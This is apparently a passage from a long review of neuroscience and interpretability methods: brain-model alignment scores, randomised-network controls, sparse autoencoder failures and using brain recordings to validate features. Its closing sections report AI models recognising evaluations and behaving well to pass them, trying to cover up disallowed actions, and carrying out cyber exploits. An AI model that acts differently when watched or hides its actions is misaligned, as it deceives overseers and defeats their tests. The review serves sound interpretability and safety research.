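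Hadidi and colleagues suggest that trained language models all rely on similar features to predict these recordings. Hosseini and colleagues made a similar argument in 2024, but their test sentences came from the same passages as their training sentences, which can inflate the scores. Even if the suggestion is right, the shared features could be as simple as position and word meaning.

The critique is limited to three fairly small sets of recordings, and noise in small datasets handicaps models with thousands of dimensions more than it does a few simple features. Hadidi and colleagues also point out that position may be relevant to comprehension, since activity at many of the ECoG electrodes builds up as a reader works out what a sentence means. They reviewed 28 studies that used other recordings, and only one shuffled its test data in the problematic way. Studies with longer, more natural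 stories have often found that models that are better at predicting the next word also match the brain better.

Models trained on sound show a similar pattern. Mesgarani (2026), in *PLOS Computational Biology*, compares three speech models with ECoG recordings of people listening to a podcast. Six families of interpretable features, ranging from the sound spectrum to phonemes, grammar and meaning, accounted for most of the match between the models and the brain. The models also captured some information about meaning that the lower-level features could not explain, and this part grew with model size and the amount of context. Because the six families include meaning, the finding helps identify what the models and the brain share more than it casts doubt on the match.

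Other controls show that training on language does matter. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2025) compared 19 text models with three transformers trained on proteins, using one of the passage experiments that Feghhi and colleagues had analysed. The match with the brain disappeared for the protein models. Removing position information from the text models lowered their scores by up to 0.4. That fits the view that position accounts for much of the match, but the scores may also have fallen because models trained with position information process sentences badly without it.

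### Abstraction instead of prediction

A model's middle layers usually predict brain activity best, and next-word prediction may not explain why. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026) propose in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* that these layers contain the richest abstract description of the text, before the later layers narrow it down to a guess about the next word.

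They measured richness by intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which the activations vary. A sheet of paper rolled into a tube occupies three dimensions, but its intrinsic dimension is two, because two numbers are enough to locate any point on it. A layer with thousands of neurons can likewise have an intrinsic dimension of only a few dozen.

The team compared six language models and three speech models with fMRI from three people, who each heard about 20 hours of stories, and with ECoG from nine people who heard a 30-minute podcast. Across all the layers of all the models, a layer's intrinsic dimension correlated with how well it predicted brain activity, at 0.72 for fMRI and 0.43 for ECoG. Surprisal tracked brain prediction less closely. The last layer of a language model always predicted the next word best, but the layer that best predicted brain activity came 40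 to 70 percent of the way through. When the team entered both measures into one statistical model of the fMRI scores, surprisal had no effect beyond that of intrinsic dimension.

Correlations across layers are easy to obtain, because any two quantities that rise and then fall will correlate if they peak at similar layers. For example, the share of semantic features that Guo and colleagues measured could also explain the same peak. The changes during training are more persuasive, because as one of the models learned, the peak in intrinsic dimension moved from layer to layer and settled where the brain predictions also came to peak.

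Cheng and colleagues also retrained a speech model to predict fMRI responses, which raised both the intrinsic dimension of its activations and the amount of information about meaning in them. But when they replaced the models' activations with random features of even higher intrinsic dimension, the correlation with fMRI responses levelled off at about 0.04, compared with more than 0.1 for the best layers of the trained models. They conclude that high dimension results from learning rich features and is not the reason for the match.

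These results count against the idea that a layer resembles the brain *because* it is good at predicting the next word. Training on next-word prediction may still matter, since it produced the middle layers. Cheng and colleagues accept this, and suggest that other sufficiently complex tasks might produce similar layers. They also acknowledge that intrinsic dimension doesn't identify which features the brain and the model share.

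The kind of training material may matter as much as abstraction. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) compares training on natural language with training on computer code, and concludes that natural language shapes a geometry that matches the brain. Code also demands abstraction, so abstraction in general can't be the whole explanation. But one of the paper's two benchmarks is the set of story recordings on which Feghhi and colleagues found GPT-2 XL no better than chance. The conclusion should therefore rest mainly on the other benchmark, the averaged responses of five people to 1,000 short sentences.

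### From a match to convergence

Even a match that survives all these controls may not be convergence, partly because linear regression is flexible. In the example of topics and animals, a regression predicted the brain region's activity perfectly from the model because it could ignore the topic. A regression from the brain region to the model would fail, because the region's activity contains no information about the topic. Testing both directions would reveal a mismatch that doesn't show up in an ordinary brain score. York University (2026) describes a study that found mismatches of this general kind in vision models, and a method for identifying which parts of a network truly match brain activity.

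Comparing several regions at once also makes the test stricter. *Only Brains Align with Brains* uses the fact that each visual region resembles some regions more than others. A model that truly matches one region should show the same pattern of resemblance to the others. These patterns were very stable from person to person, but even the top-ranked vision models often failed to reproduce them, and models with nearly equal ordinary scores performed differently on this test. Researchers could run the same test on the frontal and temporal language areas.

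A deeper problem is that language models and brains are not independent. Han and colleagues compare the division of labour in their models to echolocation, which evolved separately in bats and in whales and dolphins. That comparison is persuasive only if models and brains also developed separately, but people wrote nearly all the text that language models learn from. The text reflects which things people distinguish, group together and consider worth mentioning. A model that predicts this text well has to pick up those distinctions, whether or not another kind of intelligent system would arrive at them.

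The matches are still informative, because text contains no instructions for arranging neurons or activations, yet training on it produces a geometry like the hippocampus's or separate neurons for separate domains. Models also don't inherit everything. *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* found that the aspects of brain responses to stories that language models explain poorly mainly involve social and emotional understanding and common sense about the physical world. Training GPT-2 XL further on these subjects improved the match. We would expect this if the resemblance depends on how much human knowledge a model has absorbed, but it also fits the Platonic hypothesis, on which any better model of the world should be more brain-like.

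To separate the two explanations, researchers need systems that learned about the world without human language. A network trained only on video and sound, with no captions or speech, would be a good candidate. If its geometry for animals, tools and places matched the hippocampus as well as a language model's does, human writing could not be the source of the match. People would still have chosen what to film, so continuous camera footage would be better than clips.

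## Testing the shared methods where the right answer is known

Nobody has a complete account of how a brain or a large language model works, so a plausible result from either is hard to check. But engineers designed every part of a computer chip, so researchers can try a method on one and see whether it finds what is there and nothing else. They can run the same test on artificial data or on a network with random weights.

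### A microprocessor treated as a brain

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an Atari games console. Other researchers had photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped its 3,510 transistors in enough detail to simulate it. Jonas and Kording ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on the simulation and treated each game as a behaviour.

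For the lesion study, they forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

| Effect of the lesion | Transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games fail | 1,560 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| No game fails | 1,565 |

(The counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.) The 186 belong to general circuits, such as adders, that only one of the three games happened to need while starting, but a researcher who knew nothing about chips might conclude that some of them are "Donkey Kong transistors". Suppose a third of all games need a particular circuit at that stage. In a random set of three games, there is a 44 percent chance that exactly one needs it, which would make the circuit look specific to that game. With ten games, the chance falls to 9 percent.

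Jonas and Kording also recorded all the transistors and counted each switch from off to on as a spike. Some transistors were strongly tuned to the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, but their five examples have no direct role in setting it. These transistors probably appeared tuned because their activity differed between stages of the game. Average activity in different parts of the chip showed rhythms much like those in brain recordings, although the chip's rhythms were by-products of its computation.

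Granger causality tests whether one signal's past helps predict another signal. It correctly detected that the registers, which hold numbers in use, influence the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. In the game Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

Yan and Hayden used non-negative matrix factorisation to find their thirteen modules in the hippocampus. The same method split the chip's activity into six parts, some of which followed the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both matches are correct, but they don't explain how the chip computes anything.

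Jonas and Kording see little reason to expect the methods to do better on brains than on the chip. They accept that neurons are noisier than a processor's parts, have many more inputs and work in parallel on a far larger scale, but they argue that many of these differences should make the chip easier to analyse.

They may underrate one reason the chip is an unusually hard case for lesion studies. A game is a program stored in memory, and the same transistors can run any program. Learning changes the brain's own connections, so a region can become specialised for a task in a way that a transistor can't. Language models resemble brains in this respect, since Han and colleagues found partly separate neurons for different kinds of task.

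Another objection is that starting a game is too crude a test of function. Jonas and Kording agree that lesions would reveal more if the chip repeated a single arithmetic operation, but neuroscientists can rarely get a person to do anything so simple. They also say that better theory would have helped, because someone who knew that processors contain adders could have looked for one. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) had made a similar point with an imaginary neuropsychologist who studies a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. She correctly concludes that a computer needs its video card to display video, but still doesn't know how the computer works.

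### Networks that have learned nothing

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found voxels that seemed to respond, because it tested a great many voxels without correcting for the number of tests. Méloux and colleagues argue that AI interpretability needs a similar check, with a randomised network in place of the fish. Researchers run the same analysis on the trained network and on $B$ randomised copies, and compute

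$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random copies that score at least as well}}{B+1}.$$

Twenty copies are enough for a p-value just below 0.05.

Méloux and colleagues tried this with 100 copies. Probes on BERT told positive from negative film reviews better than chance at every layer, but never significantly better than probes on the random copies. A random network still gives different words different vectors, so the average over a sentence preserves some information about whether it contains a word like "terrible". For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the random copies.

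They also probed Pythia-160M, a small language model, for the latitude and longitude of places. The token vectors alone explained about 45 percent of the variance, and they still explained about 38 percent after passing through randomised layers. The trained layers eventually did clearly better than the random ones. If the researchers had compared the trained layers only with chance, they would have credited those layers with information that was already in their input.

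SAEs have the same problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of them. Another language model described 100 features from each SAE, then used each description to judge where the feature was active. In the largest model, the scores for these judgements overlapped between the trained and randomised versions. A control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared scored near chance.

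Random layers can pass on structure that is already in the text. If a token's vector is a sum of feature directions, $x = \sum_i f_i d_i$, then multiplying it by any matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = \sum_i f_i\,(W d_i).$$

The directions change, but the same few features are active, so an SAE can find a feature for "papers" in a network that has learned nothing about papers. However, Heap and colleagues found that features in random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, while in trained networks the features in later layers covered a wider range. Researchers should therefore compare an encoding model built from SAE features with one built from a randomised network, especially since untrained transformers can also predict brain responses.

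### Good reconstruction, wrong features

Tests on a random network can reveal false discoveries but not missed ones. To measure missed discoveries, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*) created 3,200 artificial features in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They gave four SAE designs the correct dictionary size and sparsity.

| SAE design | Features found when all are equally common | Features found when a few are common and most are rare |
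|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

In the second test, every design explained about 71 percent of the variance, so the reconstruction score did not show how many features were missing. Nearly all the features the SAEs found were common ones. The test is demanding because 100 dimensions are very few for so many features, but TopK's 99.9 percent shows that an SAE could in principle solve the easier version. The NLDisco pipeline for neural recordings also recovered known features from synthetic data, but TopK's fall to 43 percent shows that such a success can depend heavily on a single property of the data.

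Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the layer Lepori and colleagues used to predict brain responses. In one version, each dictionary direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. These SAEs scored about as well as ordinary ones on interpretability (0.87 vs. 0.90), on finding a single feature that tracks a given concept (0.69 vs. 0.72), and on editing one fact without disturbing others (0.73 vs. 0.72).

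But a direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its random start can still move well toward a true feature. For example, adding 0.8 times the random start to 0.6 times a true feature perpendicular to it gives a direction whose cosine with that feature is 0.6, compared with about 0.02 for two typical random directions in this space. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the editing score fell to about 0.6 and the explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58. So learning the directions does matter, even though strongly restricting them barely changes the interpretability score. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than a verdict against SAEs.

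### Different dictionaries from the same network

SAEs trained from different random seeds can learn different dictionaries. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in an independently trained SAE. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict text. The unstable ones had little effect individually, and most responded to rare surface details of the text. However, the unstable features lay in lower-dimensional subspaces that did reappear across SAEs.

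Suppose activations are spread evenly in all directions across a plane. One SAE might describe the plane with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another with (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both describe the same plane, but no direction in one dictionary has a cosine above 0.71 with any in the other. A voxel's list of features could therefore change with the SAE's random seed, even with the same brain data and regression. Reporting how well the whole plane predicts the voxel would be safer. The features that Lepori and colleagues found in many voxels are probably less affected than rare ones, but repeating their analysis with dictionaries from several seeds would show whether this is true.

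The features an SAE learns also depend on the amount of training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on less data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on Gemma-2-2B, only 2 percent of features closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29 percent after 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to the reference. At 9,000 words an hour, a person would need more than 500 hours to hear 5 million words. SAEs for neural recordings have much smaller dictionaries and may need less data, but good reconstruction of the recordings does not guarantee that the same features would reappear in an SAE trained on more data.

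### Features that split or fail to respond

A larger dictionary often divides one feature into several narrower ones, an effect called feature splitting. For example, a network might represent the time of year as a point on a circle. An SAE that can use only one feature at a time loses up to half of a point's squared length if it has four evenly spaced directions, but at most 7 percent if it has twelve. The larger dictionary reconstructs the circle better but turns one continuous property into twelve features. A brain region that followed the time of year would then appear to respond to twelve separate features, or to whichever few of them Lasso selected.

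Absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one, is harder to notice, because the texts that activate a feature don't include the cases it misses. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts similar to those that activated each feature, and measured how often the new texts activated it too. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 activated on at most half of their new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth.

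The new texts did not cause the failures. Human judges rated 79 percent of the texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its original examples, compared with 83 percent of the texts that did activate it. Only about 6 percent of the interpretable features had this problem, but Tian and colleagues had already excluded nearly four fifths of their sample, including the rarest features. They also found lower sensitivity in larger dictionaries.

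### Features over time

An SAE processes each token separately. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, show that this amounts to an assumption about language. If $z_t$ is the set of feature activities at token $t$ and $R$ is the sparsity penalty, the training objective treats the probability of a whole passage's features as

$$P(z_1,\dots,z_T) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T} e^{-\lambda R(z_t)}.$$

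This is a product of separate terms, so the features at one token are assumed to be independent of those at every other token. Shuffling the tokens' vectors would not change the loss.

Real activations are far from independent. In the models Lubana and colleagues studied, the vectors of the previous 500 tokens accounted for up to 80 percent of the variance in the current one. By chance, 500 random directions in 2,304 dimensions would capture about 22 percent. The number of dimensions the activations occupied also grew as the text went on, while a standard SAE is built on the assumption that about the same number of features are active throughout.

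Under this assumption, an SAE can still learn a feature for hospitals that stays active for a hundred words. The assumption is more harmful when a passage has built up more information than the SAE's limited number of active features can express. Lubana and colleagues' alternative first predicts each vector from its context, then uses sparse features to describe only the unpredicted part. It correctly parsed sentences that mislead the reader at first, like the one about the dog found in the park, and identified boundaries between events in stories. Standard SAEs struggled with both. Separating slow from fast information would also help with brain recordings, where a slowly changing topic can look like prediction or attention.

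### Neuroscience's mistakes as a guide

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that interpretability researchers are repeating errors that neuroscientists took decades to recognise. They advise asking how much a result depends on the measurement, and treating the choice of what to study, such as neurons, features or circuits, as a hypothesis. For example, researchers could still decode what an animal was doing from its prefrontal cortex after excluding the neurons that were individually selective for that behaviour. Hu and colleagues then separate several conclusions that are easy to confuse.

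| Finding | What it leaves open | Example from neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| A decoder can read some information | Whether the system uses it | Many visual areas carry information about an object's category, but only some predict how people categorise it |
| Disabling a part changes behaviour | What the part does | Silencing one area of a songbird's brain can disturb another |
| Several parts each have a role | How the parts depend on one another | Either side of a mouse's motor cortex can restore the other |

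The mouse experiment shows how to answer the last question. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons on both sides of its motor cortex carry the plan. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its planning activity recovered quickly, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the wait ended. Each side can therefore maintain the plan and help restore it in the other, which silencing one side alone could not have shown. The same design suits a language model with backup attention heads.

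Finally, Hu and colleagues advise researchers to look for what stays the same across conditions, and to change the level of explanation if necessary. They cite the SAE features that vary between seeds while their subspaces reappear. They argue from examples and don't specify how much evidence each step needs. Their argument is most useful for identifying which experiment a given claim is missing.

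### Why a language model is the better test bed

A method's failure is much easier to interpret in a language model than in a brain, because researchers can record, copy and rerun the model in full. If an SAE trained on spikes finds nothing sensible, the cause could be noise, unrecorded neurons, too little data or the SAE itself. Testing a neuroscience method on a complete, noiseless recording of a model rules out most of those explanations for a failure.

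Researchers could use this access to test the main claim about polysemantic neurons in the hippocampus. They would build three networks, one with a single feature per neuron, one with features in superposition and one with random weights. They would feed each network the words from the podcast study, record 498 of its neurons, add realistic spike noise and repeat Yan and Hayden's analysis. The finding in patients would be more convincing if the analysis distinguished the networks, but would mean little if all three appeared to have polysemantic neurons.

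Researchers can't make a randomised copy of a brain as they can of a language model. The nearest control may be a listener who doesn't know the story's language and so hears the same sounds without understanding the words. But that listener's brain has learned another language, so it is a much weaker control than a language model with random weights.

Success on a test system doesn't guarantee success elsewhere, as TopK's results on two sets of artificial features showed. Artificial data can also favour a method by matching its assumptions. Korznikov and colleagues generated features that were active independently of one another, which suits SAEs better than real language does. In large models, researchers know the right answer for only a few behaviours, so they usually can't tell how much a method has missed.

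Failure on a test system is not conclusive either, since lesions may work better on a brain than on a general-purpose chip. Researchers can make a simulation more like a brain by adding noise, unrecorded neurons and slow drift one at a time to find out which makes a method fail, but they can't add properties of the brain that nobody has discovered yet.

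## Whether agreement with the brain supports a claim about an AI system

Researchers have no known answer to check most of an SAE's features against in a large model. Brain recordings might be a partial substitute. A feature that also predicts brain activity may be less likely to be an artefact, meaning a direction the SAE reports that doesn't correspond to any single property the model represents. An SAE's design and random seed influence its dictionary but not a volunteer's brain, so a match with the brain looks like independent support. The strength of that support depends on how often artefacts also match the brain.

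### Using visual cortex to choose features

The work closest to using the brain this way is on vision models. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, trained an SAE on each layer of six image networks. They ran the networks on photographs that eight people had viewed during fMRI, up to 10,000 per person. In the visual cortex, they studied four early regions and five that respond most to faces, bodies, places, written words or food.

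The team computed the correlation between every voxel and every feature across the photographs, then assigned each voxel the feature that correlated with it best. For comparison, they fitted an ordinary encoding model to each network.

| Network and what it learned to do | Best single feature, average over voxels | Encoding model, average over voxels |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP transformer (match images to captions) | 0.233 | 0.275 |
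| CLIP ResNet50 (the same, with a convolutional design) | 0.231 | 0.190 |
| MAE (fill in hidden parts of an image) | 0.225 | 0.223 |
| DINOv2 (learn from images without labels) | 0.216 | 0.264 |
| ImageNet transformer (name the main object) | 0.207 | 0.259 |
| SAM (outline objects) | 0.198 | 0.242 |

The paper's headline correlation of 0.76 comes from the single best pairing of a voxel and a feature in any participant. The average correlations are more representative, and they are too high to be due to chance. The CLIP transformer's 12 layers have about 147,000 features in total, and if none were related to a voxel, the best of them would still reach a correlation of only about 0.05 with it over 9,000 photographs.

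Ruling out luck is not enough, because an artefact can also match a voxel if it contains part of a true feature. Suppose a voxel correlates at 0.40 with a true feature for faces and not at all with an unrelated feature for stripes. An SAE direction that blends the two equally still correlates with the voxel at 0.40/√2, or 0.28. That is above the average best match for every network in the table. Mao and colleagues also used each feature's value *before* the ReLU, when it is only a weighted sum of the network's activations. The comparison therefore tests directions in activation space and makes no direct use of the sparsity that is supposed to separate true features from blends.

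The 2025 paper reports no results for untrained networks, random directions or mismatched photographs, so we can't tell how well artefacts would have scored. Its other checks don't show this either. In one, the team compared the geometry of the directions assigned to voxels with the geometry of the encoding models' weights, which they treated as the ground truth about the brain. Both come from the same scans and the same network, so some agreement is to be expected anyway. The CLIP transformer, which had the best average match with single voxels, scored lowest on this check (0.19, compared with 0.50 for MAE). The weights are also a doubtful standard. An encoding model could copy any single feature from the same layer, so it should do at least as well as the best one, but for CLIP ResNet50 it did worse, which suggests a poor fit.

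Another check scored each network between 0.87 and 0.94 on how closely the order of its layers follows the order of the visual regions. But the paper's formula gives high scores easily. If 70 percent of the voxels were in the later regions and every voxel matched the same layer, the score would be 0.84.

The most intuitive result is that features chosen for their match with a brain region respond to the kind of image that region responds to most. In the CLIP transformer, the feature most similar to the face area was most active on pictures of faces, and the same held for bodies, places, words and food. This shows that the procedure works as intended, but any direction that follows the face area across thousands of photographs has to respond to faces, including the direction that blends faces and stripes.

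A later version, *SAEs-BrainMap*, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 and describes brain activity as "objective probes" for identifying features. According to Mao's (2026) conference slides, the team took the 100 features that correlated most with each region, then used CLIP and text prompts to judge whether the images that activated them showed the expected content. Checking 100 features is much better than showing a few examples, but when the features come from CLIP, its mistakes may affect both the features and the check. Mao claims only that the selected features' preferences appear consistent with those of the regions.

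It is also unclear what the brain adds here. Researchers could identify face features using photographs labelled "face", without a scanner. Brain data would be more useful for voxels whose preferences nobody has labelled, but researchers would then also have to work out what those voxels respond to. *From Activation to Causality* (2026) warns that even a strong response to a concept doesn't establish that a region represents it, because the region may be responding to something that tends to accompany the concept. For example, the feature that best matched the food area also matched early visual cortex. Mao and colleagues suggest that this is because recognising food requires a lot of low-level information, but the reason may instead be that pictures of food have distinctive colours and textures. *From Activation to Causality* addresses this problem by generating controlled images, which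 could also help separate true features from blends in a network.

### How much a match should raise confidence

Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. The odds that a feature is real, once we learn that it matches the brain, are

$$\frac{P(\text{real}\mid\text{match})}{P(\text{artefact}\mid\text{match})} = \frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{artefact})} \times \frac{P(\text{match}\mid\text{real})}{P(\text{match}\mid\text{artefact})}.$$

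The last fraction determines how much the match is worth. The numbers in this table are invented, and each row starts from even odds.

| Real features that match | Artefacts that match | Confidence after a match | Confidence after no match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 57% | 33% |
| 80% | 10% | 89% | 18% |
| 20% | 2% | 91% | 45% |

In the top two rows, real features match equally often, but a match is much stronger evidence that a feature is real when artefacts rarely match. A high match rate among the features that researchers believe in is therefore incomplete evidence without the match rate among artefacts. In the bottom row, a match is very informative, but a failure to match means little because most real features have no counterpart in the brain recordings.

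Repeating the comparison in more people doesn't necessarily help, because the matches may not be independent. A blend of faces and stripes that matches one person's face area will probably match everyone else's for the same reason. Eight independent matches would raise confidence from 50 percent to 91 percent at the rates in the first row, but testing eight people mainly shows that the match is reliable, and an artefact can also match reliably.

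### Which controls measure the artefact rate

If researchers pair each brain response with the wrong photograph, nearly all matches should disappear. This test catches errors in the statistics and shows how high the best of many features can score by chance. It can't distinguish 60 percent from 10 percent, because an artefact that varies with something in the photographs loses its match just as real features do.

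An untrained network is a more useful control. As with text, its activations keep some structure from the input. For images, this structure includes brightness, contrast and position, and early visual cortex responds to these too. If 60 percent of the features an SAE finds in the untrained network match the brain, a match in a trained network is poor evidence that the network learned the feature. The untrained network has to go through the same full procedure as the trained one, including the search for the best feature for each voxel.

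Untrained networks can't reveal blends of learned features, so researchers need random directions in the trained network to detect them. These directions should vary as much across photographs as the SAE features do, because high-variance directions tend to follow the main differences between images and so match voxels more easily. For language, Guo and colleagues used a variance-matched baseline made up of other SAE features, so it compared semantic features with other SAE features and didn't test whether SAE features themselves are special.

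The part of the activations that the SAE failed to reconstruct predicted brain responses at only 0.031, so the SAE lost little that matters for predicting the brain. But the tests on artificial features showed that an SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding the right directions.

Researchers could also make artefacts on purpose, by mixing random pairs of features from a dictionary, and run the mixtures through the same test. SAEs trained with different random seeds find partly different features, so researchers could check whether features that reappear across seeds match the brain more often than equally common features that don't.

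The network's own neurons are another baseline. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition, and that most neurons are understandable without an SAE, even in very large models. If so, an SAE may add artefacts to a network that didn't need one. But in the vision study by Longon, Klindt and Khosla, replacing neurons with SAE features typically raised similarity to brains. This result gives some support to SAE features in general, but it doesn't show which individual features are real.

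### When the same tool produces both sides

If an SAE trained on a model and another trained on brain recordings learn similar dictionaries, the similarity could come from the SAEs. Suppose the model and the brain both represent the time of year as a point on a circle, and each SAE describes that circle with twelve evenly spaced directions. Once the circles are aligned, every direction in one dictionary lies within 15 degrees of a direction in the other, which gives a cosine similarity of about 0.97 or higher. The brain and the model would appear to share twelve features, although each represents one continuous property.

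Agreement between the brain and a network is stronger evidence when the methods used on each make different assumptions, because an artefact of one method is less likely to appear in the other. Mao and colleagues trained SAEs only on the networks, while researchers usually find brain regions such as the face area by comparing responses to different kinds of picture. Even with different methods, the evidence isn't fully independent when the two systems have a common source, as with brains and language models trained on human writing.

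### What a brain match cannot support

A match with the brain, like a successful probe, shows that information is present in a network but not that later layers use it. Defenders of brain-based validation can reply that they make only the reasonable claim that the network represents this information, but most people who want to monitor or correct a model need to know what affects its behaviour.

Choosing features by how well they match the brain would also bias our picture of the model towards what it shares with people. For example, a language model may need features for word fragments, which listeners never encounter. fMRI adds a bias towards broad and common properties, which may partly explain why general features did best in the study by Lepori and colleagues. A real but rare feature would usually fail such a test, and many features that matter for safety are probably rare.

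Hardly any brain data is suitable for testing claims about safety. The available recordings mostly come from people listening to stories, reading sentences or looking at photographs. Suppose researchers think a feature marks deception by the model, but it actually represents the *topic* of deception. The feature could match a listener's brain activity whenever a character lies, but it would also be active when a model honestly explains what a lie is. The safety claim would be wrong even though the match was real.

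Better recordings would have to come from people who are deceiving someone, with equally difficult honest statements for comparison. This is hard to arrange because a volunteer who lies on a researcher's instructions isn't really deceiving the researcher. Awareness of being tested, another property that safety researchers look for in models, is even harder to study this way. Everyone in a scanner knows they are taking part in a study, so researchers can't compare their recordings with those of people who don't know.

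### Evidence from inside the model

Interventions test a claim about an AI system in that system itself. In steering, for example, researchers add a direction to a model's activations or subtract it, and observe what the model does. When Anthropic evaluated Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing tests had fallen to zero. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When researchers subtracted a direction for this recognition, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 percent.

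The logic of the table applies here too, because an arbitrary direction might also disturb the model enough to change its behaviour. The steering should therefore be compared with random directions of the same length. If those leave the rate near zero, the effect of the steering is unlikely to be an artefact. Nanda and colleagues describe the steering as only a partial fix, so 8 percent isn't necessarily the rate at which the model would misbehave if it never suspected a test.

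Steering can also distinguish between features that look equally convincing based on their activity alone. Anthropic researchers Goel, Kauvar and Turner report in *Circuits Updates* (2026) that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer the model. Anthropic asks readers to treat these updates as preliminary, but if the result holds, two features could be active on exactly the same inputs, and so match the brain equally well, while only one affects the output.

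Ablation provides a complementary test, although backup components and disturbed neighbours complicate it, as they do lesion studies. *Inside the Visual Mind* (Li, 2026) combines ablation with an idea from neuroscience. It looks for concepts in vision transformers at several levels, from edges and colours to objects and whole scenes, much as neuroscientists describe the visual system. It then steers the networks and suppresses spurious concepts, targeting errors such as colour bias and reliance on the background. Neuroscience provides a hypothesis about what to look for, and the intervention tests it in the network. This seems a better use of neuroscience than treating a match with the brain as validation.

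A label should also predict what happens on inputs that nobody used to choose it. If a feature supposedly marks the model's recognition that it is being tested, researchers can write new tests and ordinary requests, predict where the feature will be active and how removing it will change the model's behaviour, and then check. A label based on an artefact could predict a few cases correctly, but it is unlikely to keep doing so when researchers look for cases where it should fail.

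### Anthropic's turn to near-term tools

Some of the largest interpretability teams now put less weight on finding a complete and correct set of features. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues wrote that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving problems directly and measuring progress by results. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic. The team there had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside more basic research on how models think and generalise.

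Lindsey explains that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while the need for usable tools has grown. Newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so relying on what they write is riskier. Models have also carried out cyber exploits against real systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and investigators want to know what was happening inside the model at the time.

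*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of a language model together, one to describe an activation vector in words and the other to rebuild the vector from that description. The method resembles an SAE with a paragraph of text in place of the sparse features. It has the same weakness, because training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true descriptions.

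Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore looked for other evidence. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. The team checked such findings with other interpretability methods and by varying the prompts. They also gave the tool to AI agents investigating a model that researchers had trained to be misaligned, and these agents did better than agents without it. The correct answer in that test was known, and it concerned the kind of behaviour the tool is meant to detect. Anthropic already uses tools of this type in its monitors, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

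Brain data could still play a modest role by helping researchers decide which features to test first. To check whether it does, they could steer the model separately with 100 features that match the brain and 100 equally common ones that don't. The match would be a useful guide if 60 of the matched features and 30 of the others changed behaviour as their labels predicted, but it would hardly be worth the cost of the scans if the counts were 60 and 55.
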